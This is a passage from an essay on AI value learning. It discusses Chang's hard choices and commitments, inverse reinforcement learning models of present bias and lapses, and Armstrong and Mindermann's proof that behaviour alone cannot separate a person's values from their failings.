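Chang distinguishes given reasons, which come from facts outside a person's will, such as a lawyer's salary, from will-based reasons, which come from the person's own act of committing. When Leila's given reasons leave the two careers on a par, she can commit to the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and her commitment makes that excitement an additional reason for her to choose philosophy. She may then have most reason to become a philosopher. Another student in exactly her position could commit to financial security and have most reason to become a lawyer, and neither would be making a mistake.

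In *Commitments, Reasons, and the Will* (2013), Chang illustrates this with a woman who is casually dating Harry. She visits him in hospital, notices his bedpan is full, and thinks the nurses should deal with it. If she later commits to Harry, a full bedpan may give her a reason to empty it herself. Chang argues that no ordinary mental state explains the change. Other people can believe Harry is wonderful without being committed to him, and merely intending to give him a kidney doesn't create a reason to do so. Chang concludes that committing is an act of will by which the woman makes Harry's needs count as reasons for her. Chang compares this to making up a word, which has a meaning for its inventor as soon as she gives it one.

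This sense of "commitment" is narrower than the one used so far, which doesn't require an act of will. Unlike a promise, such a commitment doesn't require anyone else to accept it or even know about it.

Leila can also drift into law because it is the easiest path or because it will please her parents, without committing to either reason. Chang thinks drifting is rational, since law is no worse than philosophy, but she thinks people shape who they are by committing.

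### What Leila's choice reveals

Nothing Leila did before choosing can reveal her commitment, because she hadn't made it yet. The same is true on Nozick's view of decisions. In *How to prevent AI from taking over the world*, Chang (2021) uses this point against Russell's proposal.

Observing a choice does not by itself show how the person came to make it. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday. He may have preferred Lisbon all along, picked it arbitrarily, or deliberated until he came to prefer it. Leila's enrolment in philosophy could likewise reflect a preference she already had, a drift or a commitment.

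The difference matters to an assistant that later helps her. Suppose a law firm offers Leila a job two years into her doctorate, at a much higher salary than she had expected. If she drifted into philosophy, the offer may now be better for her than staying, and the assistant should encourage her to consider it. If she committed to intellectual excitement, she has an additional reason to stay that doesn't appear in her earlier record.

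How she responds to the offer would be some evidence. But people who drift into careers often stay in them because they have mortgages, and a committed person may leave because her mother falls ill. Chang goes further and allows that a commitment might not show in behaviour at all. She describes an unhappy wife who despises her husband and even has a policy of disregarding his interests. Chang says this woman may still be committed to him, because she may still will that his interests count as reasons for her.

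If that is right, even a complete record of someone's behaviour could fail to reveal her commitments. But many people would doubt that the wife is still committed to her husband. Watson held that someone who is never inclined to act on a value doesn't really hold it, and a similar condition seems reasonable for commitments. A learner could then get some evidence of the commitment from behaviour after the choice, but still couldn't find it in earlier behaviour.

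### Reasons bound up with identity

Christine Korsgaard also tries to explain how reasons can depend on who a person is. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she argues that people act under practical identities, descriptions under which they value themselves, such as "mother", "nurse" or "philosopher". A nurse who abandons her patients acts against a description that makes her life seem worth living to her. Korsgaard traces all reasons to such identities, whereas Chang thinks only some reasons come from the will. Chang objects that if all reasons did, people could will themselves reasons to murder. Korsgaard's answer is that valuing any particular identity commits a person to valuing humanity, in herself and in others.

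Bernard Williams wrote about ground projects, which give a person a reason to go on living. Some people have one central project, such as a cause or their art, while others have several. Frankfurt, whose theory of second-order desires came up in the discussion of the addict, later described *volitional necessity*, in which a person cannot bring herself to do something and wouldn't want to be able to. His best-known example is Martin Luther, who supposedly told his accusers that he could do no other.

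Such reasons differ from very strong preferences partly in what people will trade. Imagine two violinists who both refuse £10,000 to give up playing for good. One would accept £50,000, and the other wouldn't accept any amount. From these refusals alone, a learner can infer that £10,000 isn't enough for either violinist, but not that no amount would be enough for one of them. Further refusals would only show that larger amounts aren't enough either. *Hard Choices* similarly points out that if a single unit measured the value of both children and beach holidays, a parent could say that one child was worth twenty trips to the Maldives and a more troublesome one only ten.

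A ranking can represent a refusal to trade by placing every life with the violin above every life without it. But this is difficult to extend to a mother who refuses to exchange her daughter's safety for money. If she ranked the slightest gain in safety above everything else, she would never drive her daughter to the beach, since every car journey carries a small risk. In practice she accepts such risks for a pleasant day, but would be appalled by an offer of cash to put her daughter in the same danger. Raz thought that refusing certain exchanges is part of being a friend or a parent. On his view, someone who would sell a friendship for the right sum doesn't value it as a friend does.

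Identity-structuring reasons can also stop people from considering an option. Williams discusses a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. Williams says the man has had "one thought too many" if he saves her only after working out that he is permitted to favour her. A learner could predict his behaviour perfectly by giving his wife's life a very high utility. But it would be wrong to infer that he compared the two lives, and an assistant that sent him such a comparison would have misunderstood him.

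Finally, people care about keeping these reasons. If a café stopped selling a customer's favourite coffee, she could lose her taste for it and be no worse off. But a devoted nurse who couldn't find a nursing job wouldn't see a drug that stopped her caring about patients as a solution.

Frankfurt's account is hard to reconcile with Chang's. Chang thinks a person can withdraw a commitment at any time by ceasing to will it, although this may have bad consequences if someone else has come to rely on her. But people can't cancel a volitional necessity this way, and sometimes they don't know about it in advance. Frankfurt describes a mother who decides, after careful thought, that it would be best to give her child up for adoption. When the time comes, she finds that she can't do it.

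If Leila is like this mother, she might discover while filling in the law school forms that she couldn't bear to give up philosophy. Her earlier behaviour might then have contained evidence of what she couldn't do, perhaps better evidence than her deliberations. Chang's argument against learning from past behaviour therefore works better for commitments that begin a new part of someone's identity than for cases where an existing identity has already limited what the person can choose.

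### Ignorance and vagueness

Not everyone accepts that options can be on a par. One of the careers might be better for Leila without her knowing which. This would explain why £500 makes no difference to her, since the money doesn't help her find out.

Chang replies that people have authority over what tastes better to them, so a diner who finds neither the sorbet nor the pie tastier isn't missing any information. This is persuasive about dessert, but Leila doesn't have the same authority over how a career she has never tried will turn out. In other cases, Chang says, people need only practical certainty, like someone who is sure enough that the kitchen lights are off not to go home and check. But Chang herself says that practical certainty is harder to reach when more is at stake, as it is in choosing a career.

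John Broome has suggested that the problem is vagueness. Laitinen and Sahlgren explain his view in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices* by imagining a row of churches, ordered from least to most impressive, and comparing each with Stonehenge. The first churches are less impressive than Stonehenge and the last are more so, but for those in between it is indeterminate which is more impressive. We could likewise compare philosophy with a row of law careers, from miserable to magnificent. Leila's law career would be in the indeterminate zone, and an extra £500 a year wouldn't move it out.

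Chang objects that if it were merely indeterminate which career is better, Leila could settle the question arbitrarily. In *Human in the Loop!*, a chapter on AI and hard choices, she says that how the options in a hard choice relate never makes it permissible, by itself, to toss a coin. Choosing a career by tossing a coin does seem reckless. But Chang thinks that choices about hairstyles and toasters can be hard in the same sense, and a coin seems fine for those. Wang thinks a coin is also fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona. So people may be reluctant to toss a coin over a career because so much is at stake, in which case their reluctance doesn't tell us whether the careers are on a par.

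For a learner, whether Leila simply doesn't know which career is better matters more than whether her choice is a case of parity or vagueness. If one career is better for her, a machine with data on thousands of similar people might be able to tell her which. If the careers are on a par, or if it is indeterminate which is better, more data won't provide an answer.

*An internalist approach to hard choices* (2024) reaches a similar result without will-based reasons. On this view, a choice is hard when a person can permissibly combine her desires into more than one ranking of the options, and she resolves it by moderating how strong those desires are. Leila would still have no final ranking until she had done this.

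### The charge that reasons made at will are arbitrary

If Leila has no more reason to commit to philosophy than to law, it seems odd that committing to philosophy could give her more reason to pursue it. Chang answers that given reasons limit what people can do with their wills. A commitment can settle a choice only when the given reasons don't, so it can't justify doing what those reasons oppose. Leila was already free to choose either career, and her commitment only determines which of two acceptable lives she has most reason to lead.

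This prevents the worst results, but not all the bad ones. Schaab (2019), in *Commitment and the Second-Person Standpoint*, takes up Chang's example of Jane, who is choosing between banking and painting. Suppose the careers are on a par, and Jane makes the chance to disappoint poor loan applicants her reason for going into banking. Banking is a permissible career, so on Chang's account this nasty reason could settle the choice.

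Schaab's main objection is that a person must be able to fail to act on a genuine reason. If Leila's reason to study philosophy lasts only as long as she wills it, she may seem to escape it by changing her mind. Mara's resolution would be similarly useless if deciding to pour a drink cancelled it. Schaab proposes that a person who commits herself holds herself accountable, and so takes on an obligation to herself.

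Chang could say that a person can will something without acting on it. The unhappy wife still wills that her husband's interests count, but she ignores them, so she fails to act on a reason she has given herself. This makes it possible to fail to keep a commitment, but we would need a way to tell whether she has broken hers or dropped it. Chang suggests that a person still has the commitment if the other person's needs still strike her as reasons. The wife can apply this test to herself, but a machine watching her behaviour can't.

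### Predicting a commitment

A machine might avoid these difficulties by predicting what Leila will commit to. It could compare her with thousands of students who faced the same choice, and might be right 95 per cent of the time. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* reports that Chang accepted in a 2025 talk that machines can predict commitments. But she argued that machine and human values would still differ unless the person actually made the commitment.

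Suppose an assistant predicts that Leila would commit to philosophy, accepts the doctoral place for her and turns down law school. On Chang's account, Leila now has a career that is on a par with law but no will-based reason to pursue it. The assistant hasn't given her a worse career, so it isn't obvious what it has done wrong.

In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interview in an Oxford student newspaper, Chang compares such machines to well-meaning parents who choose their child's job, spouse and city. Their choices may be good, but the child becomes the person her parents wanted rather than someone of her own making. This is a reasonable objection to letting a machine choose, but it doesn't show that the prediction was inaccurate. Leila might even find the prediction useful, provided she still made the decision.

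### Returning hard choices to people

Chang thinks people will go on building machines that choose for them, so she proposes that these machines should recognise hard choices, stop, and wait for a person to decide. The Dartmouth's *Oxford professor Ruth Chang discusses AI and human values* (2024) reports that she calls this the parity model. The machine can rank one option as better than, worse than or equal to another, or it can hand the decision to a person, who then commits to an option or drifts into one.

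Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a project to build such systems, which Chang leads with the roboticist Nick Hawes. The project lasts one year, uses simplified "toy" models and has an AI safety grant from UK Research and Innovation, a public funding body. In the part on recruitment, the system alerts the hiring committee when two candidates are on a par. The committee's members then clarify which values matter most to them, which helps to shape the algorithm for later cases. The team is also making a prototype app for personal decisions, which uses a language model to identify hard choices, explain the values involved and ask the user about possible commitments.

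The recruitment example is more complicated than Leila's choice. Chang holds that a will-based reason is a reason only for the person who creates it. If a committee commits to originality over reliability, a reliable candidate may fairly ask why its commitment should count against her. Commitments can also end whenever people stop willing them, so a system that stores the committee's commitment would need to check regularly that the committee still holds it.

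Recognising parity is difficult in itself. Laitinen and Sahlgren point out that parity is a relation between two options, so a learner can't derive it from a separate score for each one. A conventional system needs 100 scores for 100 job applicants, but there are 4,950 pairs of applicants who might be on a par.

Wang explains why standard methods don't solve this. Some combine several objectives into a weighted total, which always makes one option better or the two equal. Others list every option that no alternative beats on all the objectives. Law and philosophy would both be on that list, but so would a fascinating job and a tedious one that pays £1 a week more, and choosing between those two is not hard.

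Wang's suggested remedy is an *ensemble*, a set of reward models that give the objectives slightly different but permissible weights. If the same option scores highest in every model, the system ranks it first. If the top option differs between models, the system classes the choice as hard. In a small example for Leila, with invented scores out of ten, model A gives excitement a weight of 0.4 and security 0.6, and model B reverses the weights.

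| Career | Excitement | Security | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy | 9 | 4 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
| Law | 5 | 8 | 6.8 | 6.2 |
| Law, slightly better paid | 5 | 8.5 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Law, more interesting and much better paid | 7 | 9 | 8.2 | 7.8 |

The two models rank law and philosophy differently, and they still do after the small pay rise, even though both rank better-paid law above law. Only the last job ranks above philosophy in both models. The ensemble therefore produces the pattern that the small-improvement argument describes.

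Wang proposes the ensemble but hasn't tested whether it works in practice. Its results depend heavily on which weights count as permissible. If the designer had given security a weight of 0.6 in one model and 0.7 in the other, both models would have chosen law, and Leila would never have heard that the choice was hard. Her past choices wouldn't show which weights she considers permissible, so the designer would have to ask her or decide for her.

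Wang also criticises Chang's proposal for not addressing the fact that advanced language models, when asked about a hard choice, can often say that it is hard and explain why. Wang doesn't think this means that the model has identified a hard choice, because it is predicting text rather than weighing objectives of its own. That distinction may matter little to a user if the assistant then acts on one of the options anyway, for example by booking the flight to Lisbon.

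Even a system that could identify hard choices would face what Wang calls the resolution problem. People can deliberate, reconsider their aims and come to prefer one option, but Wang argues that current AI systems can't revise their own objectives with comparable autonomy. Letting them do so might also lead them to pursue goals that people don't share. The alternatives are to choose at random or to ask a person. A machine can wait for Leila, who has months to decide, but a self-driving car can't hand back control every time two ways through traffic are on a par.

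## An algorithm that allows for lapses: the vegetarian and the doughnut shop

Unlike Leila's commitment, Mara's resolution already existed when she chose. The learner missed it because its choice model treats every slip as random noise. A designer who expects people to lapse could give the learner a different choice model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) made an early attempt at this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*. One of their examples is a person who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. They point out that a model could predict this person's behaviour well and still fail to identify what he values.

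### How a preference reverses

People usually give a reward less weight the longer they have to wait for it, which economists call discounting. Most models use exponential discounting, in which each step of delay multiplies the weight by the same factor. In hyperbolic discounting, the weight falls steeply at first and then flattens out. A common formula for the hyperbolic weight is 1/(1 + k × delay), where k sets how steeply it falls.

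Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 6 to someone, and a meal at a vegetarian café is worth 10 but comes one step later.

| Steps until the doughnut | Doughnut | Café meal, one step later |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6/6 = 1.00 | 10/7 = 1.43 |
| 1 | 6/2 = 3.00 | 10/3 = 3.33 |
| 0 | 6/1 = 6.00 | 10/2 = 5.00 |

From a distance she prefers the café, but at the door of the doughnut shop she prefers the doughnut. Economists call this a preference reversal. An exponential discounter never reverses in this way, because a longer wait reduces the value of both options in the same proportion. If each step multiplies value by 0.8, the café meal is worth 8 at the door and the doughnut is worth 6, so the café meal is also worth more from any greater distance.

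*Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov, 2025) cites a classic example from the economist Richard Thaler. People who would rather have one apple today than two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Experimenters can also look for such reversals by asking the same person at two different times. In *Temptation* (2024), people choose on a Monday between that Wednesday and the following one, then choose again on that first Wednesday.

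### Alice and Beth go to lunch

Evans and colleagues use a map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of the same doughnut shop. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, passes the second doughnut branch on the way, and goes in. If she had wanted a doughnut from the start, she would have gone to the first branch, which is slightly nearer, so her walk was a poor way to get either meal. Beth has similar preferences but takes a longer route that avoids the second branch, and eats at the café.

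Alice is a *naive* planner, who assumes that her later self will rank the options as she does now. Beth is a *sophisticated* planner, who correctly predicts that her ranking will change. To see the difference, suppose the first doughnut branch is four steps away and the second is five. The café is six steps away by the route past the second branch and seven by the detour. Neither route passes the first branch.

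Alice compares the café by the short route (10/7, or 1.43) with the nearest doughnut (6/5, or 1.20) and sets off for the café. At the door of the second branch, the doughnut is worth 6 to her and the café 5, so she goes in. Beth knows the short route would end in a doughnut after five steps, which is worth only 1.00 to her now. The detour is worth 10/8, or 1.25, so she takes it.

Even with her foresight, Beth would go straight to the first branch for a doughnut if the detour were one step longer, because the detour would then be worth 1.11. If the café meal were worth more than 12, she could take the short route to the café, because she would know she could resist the doughnut at the door.

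### Working back from the walk

The learner sees only the walk and has to infer the rest. It uses Bayesian inference:

1. List the possible combinations of utilities, beliefs, values of k, amounts of noise, and types of planner (naive, sophisticated, or not discounting at all).
2. Give each combination a prior probability, before looking at the walk.
3. Calculate how probable the walk would be under each combination, using the Boltzmann rule for each step.
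4. Multiply the two probabilities and rescale the results so that they add up to one.

If two combinations start out equally probable and the walk is three times as probable under the first as under the second, the first ends up three times as probable as the second.

Alice's walk rules out most combinations unless there is a lot of noise. On the map with distances, with k at 1 and a doughnut worth 6, she sets off for the café only if the meal is worth more than 8.4, and gives in at the door only if it is worth less than 12. The meal must therefore be worth more than the doughnut, but not too much more. No value of k at or below 0.25 can explain why she both sets off and gives in.

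This inference depends on having seen Alice head for the café, because her last step alone would give a learner no sign of a reversal. Mara made all ten of her evening choices at the door, so this method would also need some earlier behaviour, such as her leaving wine off the shopping list on Sunday.

Evans and colleagues also tried a harder case, in which the same person eats at a doughnut shop twice and takes the detour to the café once. A learner without a model of lapses infers that this person prefers doughnuts and treats the café trip as noise. Their learner only slightly favours the café, with a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers it, but this rises if the learner starts with a lower probability of heavy noise. Here "prefers" means that the café offers more total utility, without discounting. They split each restaurant's utility into a part on arrival and a part one step later,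 so a doughnut can be very tempting and still be worth less overall.

### Comparing the learner with people

Evans and colleagues had no independent way to check what their imaginary walkers valued, so they compared the learner's conclusions with people's. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's or Beth's walk, after two earlier trips that suggested the walker preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations about giving in to temptation or avoiding it. Because people already had this hint, the experiment mainly tested how they explain a lapse once they know the walker's preference.

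In the second experiment, 71 people saw one of the walks without the earlier trips and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned temptation less often than mistaken beliefs or ordinary preferences. For example, the walker might not have known that the nearer doughnut shop was open, or might have liked the second one better. The learner also ranked temptation below these explanations. This is a point in its favour, since people would dislike an assistant that attributed every odd route to weakness of will.

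The third experiment used the case with two doughnut trips and one detour. Of 50 people, 54 per cent thought the walker preferred the café. Evans and colleagues report a 95 per cent margin of 7 points, although the usual formula gives about 14 for a sample of this size. Either margin is compatible with an even split. Still, the result suggests that people don't simply infer that someone values most what he chooses most often.

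The names of the restaurants may also have influenced people's answers. Studies of the "true self" found that observers tend to see a person's real self in behaviour that the observers approve of, and many people approve more of vegetarian food than of doughnuts. The algorithm has no information about food, so it would reach the same conclusions if the café and the doughnut shops swapped names. An experiment with the names swapped could show whether people would too. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement.

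### Peysakhovich's two systems

In the hyperbolic model, a person has one set of utilities and discounts them unevenly. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, gives her two sets. System 1 is fast and automatic, while system 2 is slow and reflective. In his example, the person is on a diet:

| | Doughnut | Kale smoothie |
|---|---|---|
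| System 1 | 1 | 0 |
| System 2 | −1 | 1 |

System 2 makes the choice, but overruling system 1 incurs a control cost equal to the reward that system 1 loses multiplied by a number ψ (psi). For a snack right now, the doughnut is worth −1 and the smoothie is worth 1 − ψ, so she picks the smoothie only if ψ is 2 or less.

Choosing in advance is easier because system 1 discounts delayed rewards more steeply than system 2, so it loses less when the snack is further off. In his simulations, Peysakhovich sets ψ to 5, and each step of delay multiplies rewards by 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2. A person with these values who chooses directly between the two snacks takes the doughnut when the snack is immediate or one step away, and the smoothie when it is two steps away.

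Peysakhovich then simulated people walking around a grid that contained a doughnut and a smoothie. He generated 50 walks from every starting square and gave the learners the true discount rates. A standard learner inferred that these people liked doughnuts, because they ate one whenever they started nearby. Given a choice between giving them a doughnut or nothing, it would give them the doughnut, which has a system 2 value of −1.

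Peysakhovich's adapted learner correctly found that only system 1 liked doughnuts, provided it used the right version of the model. In one version system 1 expects system 2 to overrule it later, and in the other it doesn't. When he fitted the second version to people simulated with the first, the learner made the same mistake as the standard one. The opposite mismatch did less harm, and the learner still got the order of preferences right. So even a learner designed to allow for lapses can misread them if its model of how they happen is slightly wrong. All the people in these tests were simulated, so the results show only that the method works if real people resemble the model.

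### What unlimited data would leave open

Both algorithms recover a preference in particular examples. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) ask what any such algorithm could recover, even with unlimited data. In their example, the rewards are −1 for buying a gym membership, −16 for exercising, 30 for enjoying the results, and 0 for going home. Each comes one step after the last, and k is 1.

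Before buying, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. After buying, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse than going home. Skalse and Abate describe three types of agent:

- A *resolute* agent sticks to the ranking it had at the start, so it buys the membership and exercises.
- A naive agent buys the membership and then goes home.
- A sophisticated agent foresees this and goes home without buying.

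They prove that for naive and sophisticated agents, behaviour determines the reward function only up to a family of changes called potential shaping. These changes raise or lower the value of every action available in a situation by the same amount, so the agent's choice stays the same. They give no equally exact description of what behaviour leaves undetermined for resolute agents.

This can hide information an assistant needs. Suppose a second woman gets a reward of 1 from buying a membership, because she likes having a gym card, −1 from exercising and nothing from the results. If both women are naive, they behave identically, because both value buying at 1 beforehand and exercising at −1 afterwards. Adding noise by the Boltzmann rule doesn't distinguish them either, because the rule uses only these values. But if we give later rewards their full weight, the first woman would gain 14 by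 exercising and the second would lose 1. An assistant following their far-sighted preferences should encourage only the first to exercise, but it can't tell from their behaviour at the gym which woman that is.

Skalse and Abate show that the problem is general. In nearly every environment of the kind they study, for any reward function there is another that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy for an exponential discounter. This holds for all three types of agent, unless the person already discounts the first step of delay as the exponential discounter would. It holds even when the learner knows exactly how the person discounts, which is an easier task than in the broader impossibility result, where the learner doesn't know how people fall short of rationality.

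Evans and colleagues got a more definite answer because they assumed people care only about the restaurants. If Alice could also enjoy walking down a particular street, other explanations would fit. A designer who assumed nobody likes paying gym fees could likewise rule out the second woman's reward function. Such assumptions are often sensible, but the designer bases them on knowledge of people, not on the record.

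### Other explanations for delay and reversal

Economists have run into the same difficulty with real decisions. Heidhues and Strack (2019), in *Identifying Present-Bias from the Timing of Choices*, consider someone who has to finish a task, such as a tax return, by a deadline. She may put it off because she gives too much weight to the present, or because she is sensibly waiting for a less busy day. If an observer sees only when people finish and doesn't assume a particular pattern of busy days, any degree of bias towards the present can fit the data.

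In one example, the person has no bias toward the present, so the factor by which she marks down everything in the future should be 1. An analyst who assumes the wrong pattern of costs estimates it at between 0.561 and 0.819, depending on which pattern is assumed. The wrong model can fit the data so well that the analyst would struggle to notice the mistake.

Abbring and colleagues show that extra assumptions can help, for instance that some circumstance affects a person's future rewards but not her current ones. Even then, the data usually identify her overall impatience about the next step much better than they separate ordinary impatience from a special weakness for the present. The researchers suggest looking instead at whether people restrict their own future options, as some smokers and phone users do.

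Even a clear reversal need not be a lapse. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) shows that a person whose patience varies at random can produce the same pattern. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) argues that uncertainty about the future can too. It proposes distinguishing uncertainty from temptation by introducing small changes before each decision and seeing when they affect the choice. The difference matters to an assistant because an uncertain person may need information, while a tempted person may want help resisting. The same paper observes that people with self-control problems tend to notice when their behaviour conflicts with their goals. Mara's regret would therefore be useful evidence, but the learner would have to ask her about it.

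### Newer models of human limits

Recent work has extended the approach to other limits. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) infer which parts of a scene an agent attends to, and test their method on simulated drivers in scenarios taken from real roads.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, used data from 52 people crossing a simulated street and 47 overtaking on a simulated motorway. Their learner infers one reward function and allows for the person looking further ahead in some situations than in others. It correctly predicted the person's next action 64.7 per cent of the time in the street task, compared with 54.9 per cent for a standard learner. On the motorway, the figures were 71.8 and 62.9 per cent.

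These are solid gains in prediction, but a program that copied people's actions without inferring any reward did even better, at 68.9 and 79.4 per cent. The new learner's rewards also correlated strongly with the standard learner's, and we can't tell from these results which set is closer to what the participants cared about. Looking a few seconds further ahead in traffic is also very different from keeping a resolution for a week.

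Most of the field still makes the older assumption. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from sequences of choices. In the framework it describes for both fields, people maximise exponentially discounted rewards. Economists often treat the discount factor as known.

### Siding with the patient self

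In slides for a talk, Evans and colleagues say that their approach could help people "overcome biases". This assumes that Alice's preference at the door is the biased one. The reversal shows that her two rankings conflict, but not which is right. Peysakhovich raises this problem for hyperbolic models, where we have to decide which of a person's selves over time to care about before we can say that an intervention helped. His own model avoids the question only because he assumes that system 2's utility is the person's true utility.

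The assumption is reasonable for many smokers, who would say they want to quit. But it would be wrong for Huckleberry Finn, because a two-system learner would probably assign his sympathy for Jim to system 1 and help him turn Jim in. The hyperbolic model would also be wrong about Davidson's reluctant tooth-brusher, because the only systematic lapses it allows for come from giving too much weight to immediate rewards.

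### Commitments that don't pay off later

A person can also keep a commitment without expecting any later reward from it. Suppose Alice is a vegetarian because she objects to killing animals, and the shop on her way sells burgers. She chooses the café on principle, not because she expects to enjoy it more in the long run. The hyperbolic model can represent her lapse as a discounting error only by treating her principle as a later payoff, such as avoiding guilt. An assistant that accepted this would conclude that it could serve her just as well by distracting her after each burger until the guilt passed.

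Peysakhovich's model does better here, because system 2 can place a value on keeping to the diet at the moment of eating. A designer could add a similar reward for each resolution Mara keeps. But then an assistant could raise her total reward by persuading her to make resolutions she would never be tempted to break, such as not drinking before breakfast. The designer could reward only her resolution about weekday drinking, but that reward should disappear if she reasonably changes her mind, so the learner would need to know when she had.

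Skalse and Abate's resolute agent seems closest to someone with a commitment, since it carries out a plan that it no longer prefers. However, its behaviour depends on the starting time the model uses. If the gym example began just after the agent had bought the membership, a resolute agent would go home, because it would prefer that at the start. Similarly, a resolute Mara might abstain on Tuesday if the model started on Sunday, but drink if it started on Tuesday at seven. Mara's resolution on Sunday gives her a reason to go by that day's ranking, but the model includes only the ranking.

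## Why behaviour alone cannot separate values from failings

A designer who models Mara as a hyperbolic discounter has already decided how she goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a machine cannot instead learn both her values and her failings from her behaviour alone, however much of it the machine observes.

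They use the word *planner* for whatever turns a person's values into her behaviour, including her skill, her biases and her weakness of will. Their set-up has three parts:

- R, a reward function, represents what she is after.
- π (pi), a policy, lists what she does in every situation she could face.
- p, a planner, takes any reward function and returns a policy.

A planner p and a reward function R together explain her behaviour π if p(R) = π. The Boltzmann rule with a particular β is one planner, and naive hyperbolic discounting is another.

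Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already has the person's full policy π. It can predict everything she would do, so watching her for longer would add nothing. It only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So even a complete record of Mara's life is compatible with every reward function, including one that ranks stubbing her toe above everything else.

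### Three explanations of Mara's drinking

At least three explanations fit Mara's seven evenings of drinking out of ten:

| Explanation | β | U(drink) − U(abstain) | Chance of drinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| She prefers drinking and chooses noisily | 1 | 0.85 | 0.7 |
| She prefers abstaining and chooses perversely | −1 | −0.85 | 0.7 |
| She has no preference and drinks out of habit | none | 0 | 0.7 |

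In the third row, the planner ignores her values altogether, so any other number would fit as well as zero. (The theorem is about policies without randomness, but the same one-line proof works for a policy that has her drink with probability 0.7.)

Observing more evenings can't help a learner decide between these explanations. The exact sequence of Mara's evenings has the same probability under each of them, 0.7⁷ × 0.3³, or about 0.0022. A learner that started out 90 per cent confident in the first explanation and 5 per cent confident in each of the others therefore ends with the same percentages, and would still have them after a thousand evenings.

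Seeing how Mara responds to a change in circumstances doesn't settle which explanation is right, because all three can fit her response. Suppose the price of wine goes up and she now drinks on half her evenings. On the first explanation, the higher price puts her off, and the gap falls from 0.85 to zero. On the second, the higher price makes drinking *more* attractive to her, so the gap rises from −0.85 to zero, yet she drinks less. On the third, she has one habit for cheap wine and another for expensive wine. The second explanation sounds absurd because hardly anyone likes wine more when it costs more and then buys less of it, but we already knew that about people before observing Mara.

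The choice of explanation matters a great deal when an assistant can either have wine delivered or hide the bottle. If the first two explanations are both possible, either action could leave Mara 0.85 worse off, and tossing a coin would leave her 0.425 worse off on average, whichever explanation was true. Armstrong and Mindermann adapt a general result of this kind. If a machine can't rule out any reward function, some reward function will make its loss at least half the largest possible loss, whatever it does.

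### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists always have many theories that fit their data, and they usually choose the simpler ones (Occam's razor). In machine learning, the same principle usually gets around proofs that learning is impossible. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that it doesn't help to separate a person's values from their failings.

They measure the complexity of an explanation, K(p, R), by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Three trivial explanations turn out to be nearly as short as any explanation can be:

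- The person does π whatever she values, and values nothing.
- She gets a reward of 1 for whatever she in fact does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational.
- She gets −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and always takes the lowest immediate reward. She is perfectly irrational.

The argument for the first of these goes as follows:

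1. Take any pair (p, R) that explains her behaviour, including the true one.
2. A short extra piece of code can apply p to R, which gives π.
3. Another short piece can wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and add a reward of zero everywhere.
4. So if c is the length of the extra code, K(trivial pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c.

A similar argument covers the other two and also applies to reversals. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives π again, because the two minus signs cancel. The reversed explanation is only a couple of minus signs longer than the original, so a learner can't use simplicity to tell whether Mara wants something or its opposite.

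The length of the extra code depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the true explanation of Mara is a single character, but only if they already knew that explanation. Adding a penalty for slow programs doesn't help either, since a planner that ignores its input runs about as fast as the policy itself.

Armstrong and Mindermann also think the true explanation is considerably longer than the trivial ones, in which case a preference for simplicity would count against it. They call this a conjecture and support it with informal arguments. A true account of someone's biases would have to include how strong each bias is in every situation. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about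 what is irrational, and can change their minds when the questions come in a different order. These arguments are plausible, but the point about reversals holds even if the conjecture is false.

People still judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, which they didn't get from observation alone. A supporter of Russell's proposal can accept this and still hold that behaviour can be a machine's ultimate source of information about preferences, provided that somebody first tells the machine how the two are related. The dispute is then about how much the machine needs to be told.

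### Assuming that people think efficiently

One modest-sounding assumption is that people do well given how little time they have to think. The psychologist Thomas Griffiths and colleagues call this resource rationality. Much that looks like bias may be a sensible shortcut, and a learner could favour planners that save effort with little loss in results.

This assumption would rule out the perverse Mara, because to pick the worse option reliably she would have to work out which option was better, and she could then choose it. It would leave the other two explanations open, because a habit of pouring a drink at seven could be a good shortcut for someone who likes wine or a leftover from before she made her resolution. The assumption is also doubtful for Mara in particular. She had plenty of time to think about weekday drinking on Sunday, and did, so what goes wrong on Tuesday may not be due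 to too little thought.

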